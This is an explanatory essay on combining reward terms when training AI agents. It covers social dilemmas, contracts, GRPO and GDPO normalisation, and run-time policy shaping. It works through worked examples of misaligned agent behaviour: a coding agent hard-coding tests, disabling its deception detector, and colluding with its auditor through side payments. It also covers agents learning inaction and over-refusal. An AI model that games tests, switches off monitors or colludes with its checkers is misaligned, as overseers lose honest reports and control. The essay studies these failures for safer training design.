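In the coin game, if the other player contributes, keeping the coins is worth 7 − 4β and contributing is worth 6, so guilt sustains cooperation once β exceeds 0.25. But if the other player keeps their coins, contributing is worth 3 − 4α, which is always less than the 4 from keeping. If both players start by keeping their coins, neither has a reason to change.

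An equal result can also be a bad one. With *f* = 0.5, contributing wastes coins. If both players contribute, they get 2 each, and if both keep their coins, they get 4 each. If only one contributes, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5. When β is above 0.75, each player still prefers to contribute if the other does, so they can get stuck at 2 each.

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents in two longer games, and smoothed rewards over time so that agents could compare rewards collected at different times. Ordinary agents failed in both games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply. Guilt increased cooperation, but envy did not. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if agents pick too many in one place. Guilt helped a little. Envy helped much more, even when only one agent in five had it, because agents could fine each other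 and the envious agent fined those who overharvested.

Penalizing an agent for having less than others is risky because the incentive that leads it to fine others for overharvesting can also lead it to sabotage them. With α = 5, one of the best settings in these experiments, an agent that is behind its only rival gains as much from taking one point from that rival as from earning five points itself, before counting the effect of its own gain on the gap.

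### Others' options and enforceable contracts

A developer can also reward an agent for what it leaves others able to do, as Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues proposed in 2021. This differs from attainable utility preservation, which measures the agent's own options. An agent that locks a shared file for its exclusive use may keep all its own options while preventing everyone else from using the file.

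Suppose the coding agent can earn a reward of 1.0 by using up the month's testing budget, which leaves a second agent able to earn only 0.2 afterwards. A frugal method would earn the coding agent 0.9 and leave the second agent able to earn 1.0. If the coding agent's objective adds the second agent's future reward with weight *w*, the frugal method scores higher when 0.9 + *w* > 1.0 + 0.2*w*, or *w* > 0.125. This calculation requires an estimate of what the second agent will want to do, and a wrong estimate could lead the coding agent to protect options that nobody needs.

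Contracts change the payoffs without changing each agent's preferences. In 2022 Christoffersen and colleagues proposed letting agents agree to enforceable transfers of reward. In the coin game with *f* = 1.5, the players could agree that anyone who keeps the coins while the other contributes must pay the contributor 2, which leaves both with 5. Contributing then earns 6 instead of 5 if the other player contributes, and 5 instead of 4 if not, so both contribute. Any payment above 1 works, and both players gain by signing. Unlike guilt, the contract also leads a pair that starts out keeping its coins to contribute. But a contract can cover only behaviour that someone can verify, and something must enforce the payment.

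### Cooperation when agents don't know the stakes

These calculations assume that agents know which game they are playing. In Orzan and colleagues' experiments, *f* varies, and each agent sees it with random error. Contributing is best whatever the other player does when *f* is 3.5, and keeping is best for both players when *f* is 0.5. Suppose an agent can't tell whether *f* is 0.5, 1.5 or 3.5, and considers them equally likely. Against a contributor, keeping earns 7.67 on average and contributing earns 7.33. Against a keeper, keeping earns 4 and contributing earns 3.67 on average. Two such agents always keep their coins, so when *f* is 3.5 they get 4 each instead of the 14 each they would get if both contributed.

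Orzan and colleagues found that uncertainty did substantially reduce cooperation where it would have been the best choice. They tried two main remedies. Under a reputation rule, agents earned a good name by contributing when paired with well-regarded players and keeping when paired with badly regarded ones. Some experiments added agents that always followed the rule. The second remedy mixed the actual payoff with an imagined one:

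$$R_i = w\,u_i(\text{actual play}) + (1-w)\,u_i(\text{play against a copy of itself})$$

An agent that treats everyone alike and knows that *f* is 1.5 earns 6 by contributing when the other player contributes, and 7*w* + 4(1 − *w*) by keeping its coins. Contributing is better if *w* is below two-thirds, and the same threshold applies when the other player keeps their coins. But the imagined payoff uses the agent's own reading of *f*, so a reading below 1 pushes the agent towards keeping its coins.

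Both remedies increased cooperation, in games where contributing was clearly the best choice and in games with mixed motives. The experiments paired players and gave each a single choice between two actions, which is far simpler than deciding whether to help another agent with its code.

### When cooperation becomes collusion

Agents can cooperate at the expense of anyone their objectives leave out. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents ask each other for favours that may damage the work of a team that isn't present. Agents granted 77.5% of requests, and in cases designed as traps, 43.9% of the favours caused harm. Penalising harm to the absent team lowered these figures to 70.5% and 24.1%.

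With the penalty, harmful favours fell from 34% of requests to 17%, while harmless ones rose from 43% to 54%. The paper concludes that the penalty made cooperation safer partly by reducing it. But if both figures cover the same requests, most of the improvement came from safer favours, because harmful favours would have fallen only to 31% if the agents had refused more often without becoming more careful. The paper also tested automatic reports of the errors that an agent's edits had caused, and found signs that these reports helped agents keep granting favours in safer ways.

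The penalty worked because it included the absent team's interests. Fairness terms that compare only the agents with one another can increase the incentive to cheat. Suppose one coding agent hard-codes its tests and earns 1.0, while another makes real attempts and earns 0.6. With an envy coefficient of 5, the honest agent's score falls to 0.6 − 5 × 0.4 = −1.4. If it hard-coded its tests too, it would score 1.0 with no envy penalty, so the envy term raises its gain from cheating from 0.4 to 2.4.

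Concern for others is just as risky in an agent whose job is to check them. In the earlier example of a solver and an auditor, a catch earned the auditor 1, minus 0.1 for the audit, and reduced the solver's reward by 2. If the auditor's reward also includes the solver's reward, multiplied by a weight *w*, a catch is worth 0.9 − 2*w* to the auditor. Above a weight of 0.45, the auditor does better by not catching the solver. A contract between the two could have the same effect. The solver would pay up to 2 to avoid a certain catch, and the auditor would accept anything over 0.9, so a payment of 1.5 would benefit both. The company would then receive hard-coded software that had apparently passed its audit.

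A company can bar auditors from making contracts with the agents they check and exclude those agents' rewards from the auditors' own. It can also include the interests of users and absent teams in the objectives of agents that work together. Informal collusion is harder to prevent, because two agents that meet repeatedly can exchange favours without a contract. For example, an auditor that ignores a solver's shortcuts may later get its own work approved in return. Changing the pairings often, or hiding whose work an auditor is checking, would make such exchanges harder to sustain.

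## Setting the weights when all the terms act together

A company training the coding agent would want several of these terms at once, and a coefficient that works for one term alone can fail when the others are present.

### The coding agent with its penalties

Suppose a deception detector flags 80% of the answers that hard-code the tests (behaviour B), 10% of real attempts (A) and 1% of honest reports of failure (C). If each flag costs λ, the expected rewards are

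$$A: 0.6 - 0.1\lambda \qquad B: 1.0 - 0.8\lambda \qquad C: 0.1 - 0.01\lambda$$

A beats B only if λ is above about 0.57, and beats C only if λ is below about 5.6. Above the upper limit, false flags reduce the reward for real attempts so much that the agent does better by reporting failure without trying.

If the detector catches only 30% of hard-coding, the lower limit rises to 2. At about 17%, the lower limit reaches 5.6 and the usable range closes, so any penalty large enough to deter hard-coding also teaches the agent not to try. At 10%, the detector flags A and B equally often, so the penalty no longer distinguishes between them. These limits assume that the detector's misses are random, but a policy that learns which cheats escape will lower the detection rate during training.

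Behaviour D switches the detector off before hard-coding, so it pays no deception penalty. Let *S* be the expected self-modification penalty, meaning the size of the penalty times the chance that it applies. D then earns 1.0 − *S*, and A stays ahead only if

$$S > 0.4 + 0.1\lambda$$

The table shows the expected rewards when *S* is 0.8.

| Behaviour | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: real attempt | 0.55 | **0.50** | 0.10 |
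| B: hard-codes the tests | **0.60** | 0.20 | −3.00 |
| C: reports failure | 0.095 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| D: switches off the detector and hard-codes | 0.20 | 0.20 | **0.20** |

At λ = 1, in a group with one answer of each kind, A has an advantage of +1.66 and B and D have −0.31 each. With the task reward alone, A had −0.20 and B and D had +0.88 each. At λ = 5, hard-coding with the detector on is by far the worst choice, but the agent does best by switching the detector off and then hard-coding.

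Raising the penalty for flagged answers therefore gives the agent more reason to disable the detector. An agent that hard-codes avoids an expected penalty of 0.8λ by switching the detector off. An agent that makes real attempts avoids 0.1λ, because the false flags stop. If a file monitor catches half of all edits, the penalty for a detected edit must exceed 0.8 + 0.2λ to deter the agent. A Lagrange multiplier doesn't solve this, since D satisfies any limit on flagged answers. The company can keep λ close to its lower limit, reduce the false flags, or put the detector where the agent can't reach it.

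### How other terms move the limits

A calibration term narrows the range for λ, because subtracting the Brier score lowers the reward for a real attempt to 0.36 but leaves the reward for hard-coding at 1.0. If an honest report of failure loses no reward, λ must now lie between 0.91 and 2.9.

A KL penalty can make up for a deception coefficient that is slightly too small. In the earlier example with only A and B, a KL penalty alone, with β = 0.1, let hard-coding rise from 1% to 36%. With a deception coefficient of 0.5 and no KL penalty, hard-coding is still the best choice every time. With both, B's lead over A is only 0.05, and hard-coding rises to 1.6%.

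### What normalisation does to the coefficients

All these limits assume that a coefficient sets how many points of one reward term offset a point of another. But GRPO adds the terms together and divides by the standard deviation within each group of answers, which changes the coefficient's effect. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that in large groups, with uncorrelated terms, the correlation between a term and the advantage equals that term's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the summed reward. For two terms with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. A term that varies little within groups therefore has little influence, however large its average value.

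In one experiment, models were trained to translate English into "easily readable Japanese", with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability score varied more. A Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese altogether. One of its English answers scored 0.99 for readability. *Two is better than one* (2026) reports a similar imbalance between two rewards on different scales, where one contributed roughly ten times as much to the gradient as the other.

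Ichihara and colleagues' remedy is to normalise each term separately and then add the results. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a method from the chip company NVIDIA, do the same with weights:

$$A_j = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_{k,j} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

Here $r_{k,j}$ is the reward of answer *j* on term *k*. A further normalisation across the whole training batch stops the advantages from growing as developers add terms.

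Liu and colleagues start from the problem that arose with confidence targets. GRPO gives two answers the same pair of advantages, here −0.71 and +0.71, however far apart their rewards are. Suppose there are two yes-or-no rewards and one answer earns neither. GDPO also gives −0.71 and +0.71 if the other answer earns one reward, but it gives −1.41 and +1.41 if that answer earns both.

With equal weights, GDPO's advantages are also zero for three answers that each total 1, where two earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. The two sets of normalised rewards are exact opposites and cancel, contrary to the paper's claim that GDPO can learn from this group. The coding agent would likewise learn nothing under either method from a group in which every answer either passes by cheating or fails honestly.

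*BalCapRL* (2026) proves that GRPO cannot distinguish two answers with the same weighted total, and treats this as lost information. But when the weights express what the company wants, two such answers are equally good and should get the same signal.

Normalising each term separately also makes the trade-off between terms shift as the agent's behaviour changes. Suppose the coding agent produces large groups containing only A and B, the tests either pass or fail, and the test reward has a weight of 1.

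| Share of answers that hard-code | Smallest weight on flags that favours real attempts |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.71 |
| 90% | 1.29 |

With a weight of 1, training discourages hard-coding while it is uncommon but encourages it once more than about 80% of answers are hard-coded. The test results then hardly vary, so normalisation magnifies the few failures. If the company subtracts the penalty before normalising, the limit stays at 0.57 whatever the mixture of answers.

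### How much the choice matters in practice

In its own paper, GDPO outperformed GRPO by varying amounts. On a test of whether models call software tools correctly, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format over five runs with GDPO, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. In mathematics, models were rewarded for correct answers and for staying within 4,000 tokens. On AIME, a set of competition problems, another 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.4% with GDPO and exceeded the length limit in 6.5% of answers, compared with 23.1% and 10.8% with GRPO. Before this training, it had scored 29.8% but exceeded the limit in 91.5% of answers, so GDPO shortened the answers with almost no loss of accuracy.

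An outside comparison found a smaller difference between GDPO and GRPO. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trained programming models of four sizes with seven reward terms. Averaged over four benchmarks, the two methods' scores differed by at most 0.2 percentage points for the three smaller models, and GDPO led by 1.6 points for the largest.

Hu and colleagues' own method changes only the number that divides the sum of the terms. They replace the variance of the total with the sum of the correlations between terms, so a term on a large scale no longer controls the divisor. This scales every advantage in a group by the same positive factor, so the coefficients keep their meaning within a group and only the influence of one group relative to another changes. Their method beat GRPO's average by 0.8 to 4.2 points.

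### When every attempt fails

Dividing by the standard deviation causes a more serious problem on tasks that the agent can't yet do. If every answer fails, the task reward is the same for all of them and only the added term *s* varies. The advantage becomes

$$\frac{\lambda s_i - \lambda \bar{s}}{\lambda \sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma_s}$$

and the coefficient disappears. Suppose 16 real attempts at a hard bug all fail and the detector wrongly flags one. The flagged answer gets an advantage of −3.9 whether λ is 0.01 or 1. On the hardest bugs, training then mostly teaches the agent to write reports that don't trigger the detector.

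Wang (2026) tested this with language-model agents doing simulated household tasks in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, a preprint by a single independent researcher. The agents earned a small extra reward when their predictions of what they would see next improved. The final success rate was 1% or lower in every run, across a tenfold range of coefficients. The agents had learned to stay in situations they could predict perfectly instead of doing the task. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, success returned to the level of agents without the extra reward.

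Removing this division doesn't always help. When Liu and colleagues removed it in the tool-calling test, accuracy stayed about the same, but the share of answers in the correct format fell to 0%. Developers have to test this choice with their own reward terms.

Wang's case also shows why it matters whether a term applies to each step or to the whole attempt. The extra reward could total no more than λ over an attempt, compared with 10 for success, but it could still produce large advantages because the software normalised all the steps of four attempts together, up to 200 values. A single value among 200 can lie about 14 standard deviations from the mean, compared with 1.5 for one among four. Wang measured advantages that reached between 5 and 9.

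Per-step penalties also add up over long attempts. If a detector checks each step of the coding agent's work and wrongly flags 1% of them, a real attempt of 50 steps averages 0.5 false flags, five times the rate assumed above. A one-step honest report of failure still averages 0.01, so the upper limit on λ falls from 5.6 to about 1.

Clipping, which cuts off rewards beyond a set value, protects against false flags but also weakens deterrence. Suppose the company never lets the coding agent's total reward for an answer go below −1. Once λ reaches 2, every flagged answer earns −1, and raising λ further has no effect. A real attempt then averages 0.44, so the agent never does better by giving up. But hard-coding averages 1 − 2*t* at a detection rate of *t*, so if the detector catches less than 28% of hard-coded answers, hard-coding earns more than a real attempt whatever the value of λ.

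### Making one reward depend on another

Changing a weight may have no visible effect when one goal is much easier than another. Liu and colleagues cut the weight on short answers from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5, and the share of overlong answers barely changed. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. The model learned to be brief within about 100 steps, and its accuracy dropped as it did.

Rewarding brevity only in correct answers gave better control. With GDPO, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% and overlong answers from 2.1% to 29.2%.

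The coding agent's reward could work the same way, with the task reward counting only if the detector doesn't flag the answer. A real attempt then earns 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 on average, hard-coding earns 0.20, and an honest report of failure earns 0.099, with no coefficient to tune. The drawback is that the detector must catch more than 46% of hard-coding (*S* > 0.46) to deter it, whereas a subtracted penalty can still work when the detector catches 30%.

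It matters which reward depends on the other. Liu and colleagues recommend making the easier reward depend on the harder one. For the coding agent, avoiding flags is easier than passing tests, so under this rule only answers that pass the tests could receive the bonus for being unflagged. Suppose that bonus is 1. Without the condition, a real attempt earns 1.5 on average and hard-coding earns 1.2. With it, a real attempt earns 1.14 and hard-coding still earns 1.2. Hard-coding becomes the best choice because honest attempts that fail the tests lose the bonus.

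### A bonus for rare events

Some behaviour that developers care about rarely comes up in training. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, trained agents to defend a simulated computer network. The task reward penalised the defender for compromised machines, for the interruption caused by restoring one, and most of all for a successful attack on operations. The reward left out three servers that mattered for confidentiality, integrity and availability.

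Harm to those servers was infrequent, so the researchers judged that an added bonus would work better than a weighted sum of separate rewards. The agent received a bonus of λ whenever its action improved protection of the chosen attribute. The researchers used ten warm-up episodes to estimate the task reward's mean and standard deviation, then normalised and clipped the task reward before adding the bonus. The task reward was therefore on a known scale, and the bonus was not clipped.

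On the original network of 16 machines, damage fell with a bonus for repairs, although such a bonus could in principle reward a defender for letting damage happen first. With λ = 3 and confidentiality as the goal, the damage score dropped from 0.61 to 0.27, while the task reward fell from −588 to −723.

On larger networks the bonus stopped working for some goals. With 61 machines and availability as the goal, the defender took almost no protective actions and the damage score was 0.61, the same as without a bonus. Mujtaba and colleagues suggest that the bonus became too sparse as the number of possible actions grew from 178 to 673, but did not test this explanation.

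### Steering a finished agent

Developers can also leave the trained policy alone and adjust its choices while it runs. This is called policy shaping. A separate model scores each available action for the behaviour of concern, and the agent draws its action from a mixture:

$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{task}}(a) + \alpha\,\pi_{\text{align}}(a)$$

The choice of action depends only on the original policy at α = 0 and only on the alignment scores at α = 1. Operators can change α at any time without retraining. Since the policy is no longer being trained, it also can't learn to evade the scoring model.

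*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tried this on ten text-based games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that labels actions such as killing and deceiving. Its classifiers recognised such actions with an average accuracy of 88.8%. The paper compared the method with an "artificial conscience", which lowers the estimated value of harmful actions during training. The last two columns show violations as a percentage of a random player's.

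| Agent | Game points | All violations | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random player | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 162 | 142 |
| Artificial conscience in training | 27.7 | 106 | 98 |
| Steered, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 79 |
| Steered, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 65 |

Steering reduced deception more than the conscience did, but it lost almost half the points at α = 0.5, and at α = 1 the agent played no better than random. The conscience removed most of the extra violations and lost about 7% of the points. The figures for all violations fell so little partly because they average over agents that each avoided only one type.

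Avoiding one type of harm could also increase another. Killing and deception were negatively correlated, probably because the games often offer deception as the milder alternative to killing. The researchers also used the same method in reverse, to push an agent trained with the conscience back towards violations. Its levels of deception and killing came close to those of the agent trained only for points. Anyone who controls the run-time settings can therefore undo much of what a training penalty achieved.

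The cyber-defence experiments also included a version of steering that switches α from 0 to 1 whenever one of the three servers is under attack. The table gives results for confidentiality, where lower damage and a task reward closer to zero are better.

| Defender | Damage, 16 machines | Task reward, 16 machines | Damage, 61 machines | Task reward, 61 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.61 | −588 | 0.61 | −2,358 |
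| Bonus in training, λ = 3 | 0.27 | −723 | 0.35 | −4,028 |
| Steered, α = 0.5 | 0.29 | −991 | 0.31 | −4,560 |
| Steered, α = 1 | 0.27 | −3,648 | 0.31 | −16,992 |
| Steered, switching | 0.28 | −970 | 0.32 | −4,332 |

The paper's main evidence that steering works better on large networks is an alignment score, the share of steps on which the defender takes an action that serves the goal. With 61 machines, this was 6% for the bonus and about 50% for steering at α = 0.5. The 50% is almost guaranteed by the design, because a mixture at that setting follows the alignment scores half the time. The difference in damage was much smaller, 0.35 against 0.31. For availability, switching cut damage to 0.08 where the bonus had achieved nothing, but the task reward fell from −2,358 to −17,074.

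Switching reduces the defender's reward only slightly when nobody attacks the protected servers. On the small network, against an attacker that left those servers alone, the switching defender earned −731, compared with −729 for the original policy and −2,964 for constant steering at α = 1. However, the switching defender reacts only after a server has come under attack.

Steering only partly removes a strong habit from the coding agent. If the trained policy always hard-codes, a mixture with α = 0.5 still hard-codes at least half the time, while a penalty above the lower limit can change the policy completely. Steering is better suited to priorities that change after training.

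### Checks for a combined objective

Developers can find out what each term contributes by retraining without it. If the company removes the self-modification penalty in the running example, D becomes the best choice. The detector then flags no deception, although every answer hard-codes the tests. Developers can also use a placebo, which keeps the term but scrambles its content. When Wang moved the prediction signal from the reward into a separate training loss, success improved. Scrambled predictions did at least as well, averaging 78.8% success against 68.6% for the real ones in one comparison. The gain therefore did not come from what the agent had learned to predict.

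A sweep should cover coefficients well below and well above the expected limits, since the coding agent fails in different ways at λ = 0.5 and λ = 5. It should also include the detection rate the company expects late in training. If behaviour hardly changes across a wide sweep, normalisation may be cancelling the coefficient's effect, as it did in Wang's runs.

The company also needs a detector whose output is never used in training. Ichihara and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as such a detector and treated its judgments as their main result. Training with GRPO raised the Llama model's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, but the judge rated its translations better than the original model's only 35.6% of the time. For the coding agent, hidden tests on a separate machine would serve the same purpose and also detect D.

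Developers should report every term separately, including the task reward before any penalties. At λ = 1 and *S* = 0.8, a total of 0.2 could come from an agent that hard-codes under the detector or from one that has switched the detector off. In Liu and colleagues' run without the division, reporting only accuracy would have hidden the complete failure on format.

Finally, developers should check for inaction, because an agent that does nothing rarely deceives anyone, breaks anything or makes an overconfident claim. They can count how often the agent declines tasks and measure its success on harmless ones, including some unlike those in training. Hu and colleagues used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter agent to complete tasks and resist malicious instructions hidden in the output of its tools. Its success on harmless tasks like those in training rose from 38% to 90%, but on a different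 benchmark it fell from 65% to 30%. Avoiding its tools would produce such a drop, though the paper doesn't establish that this was the cause.
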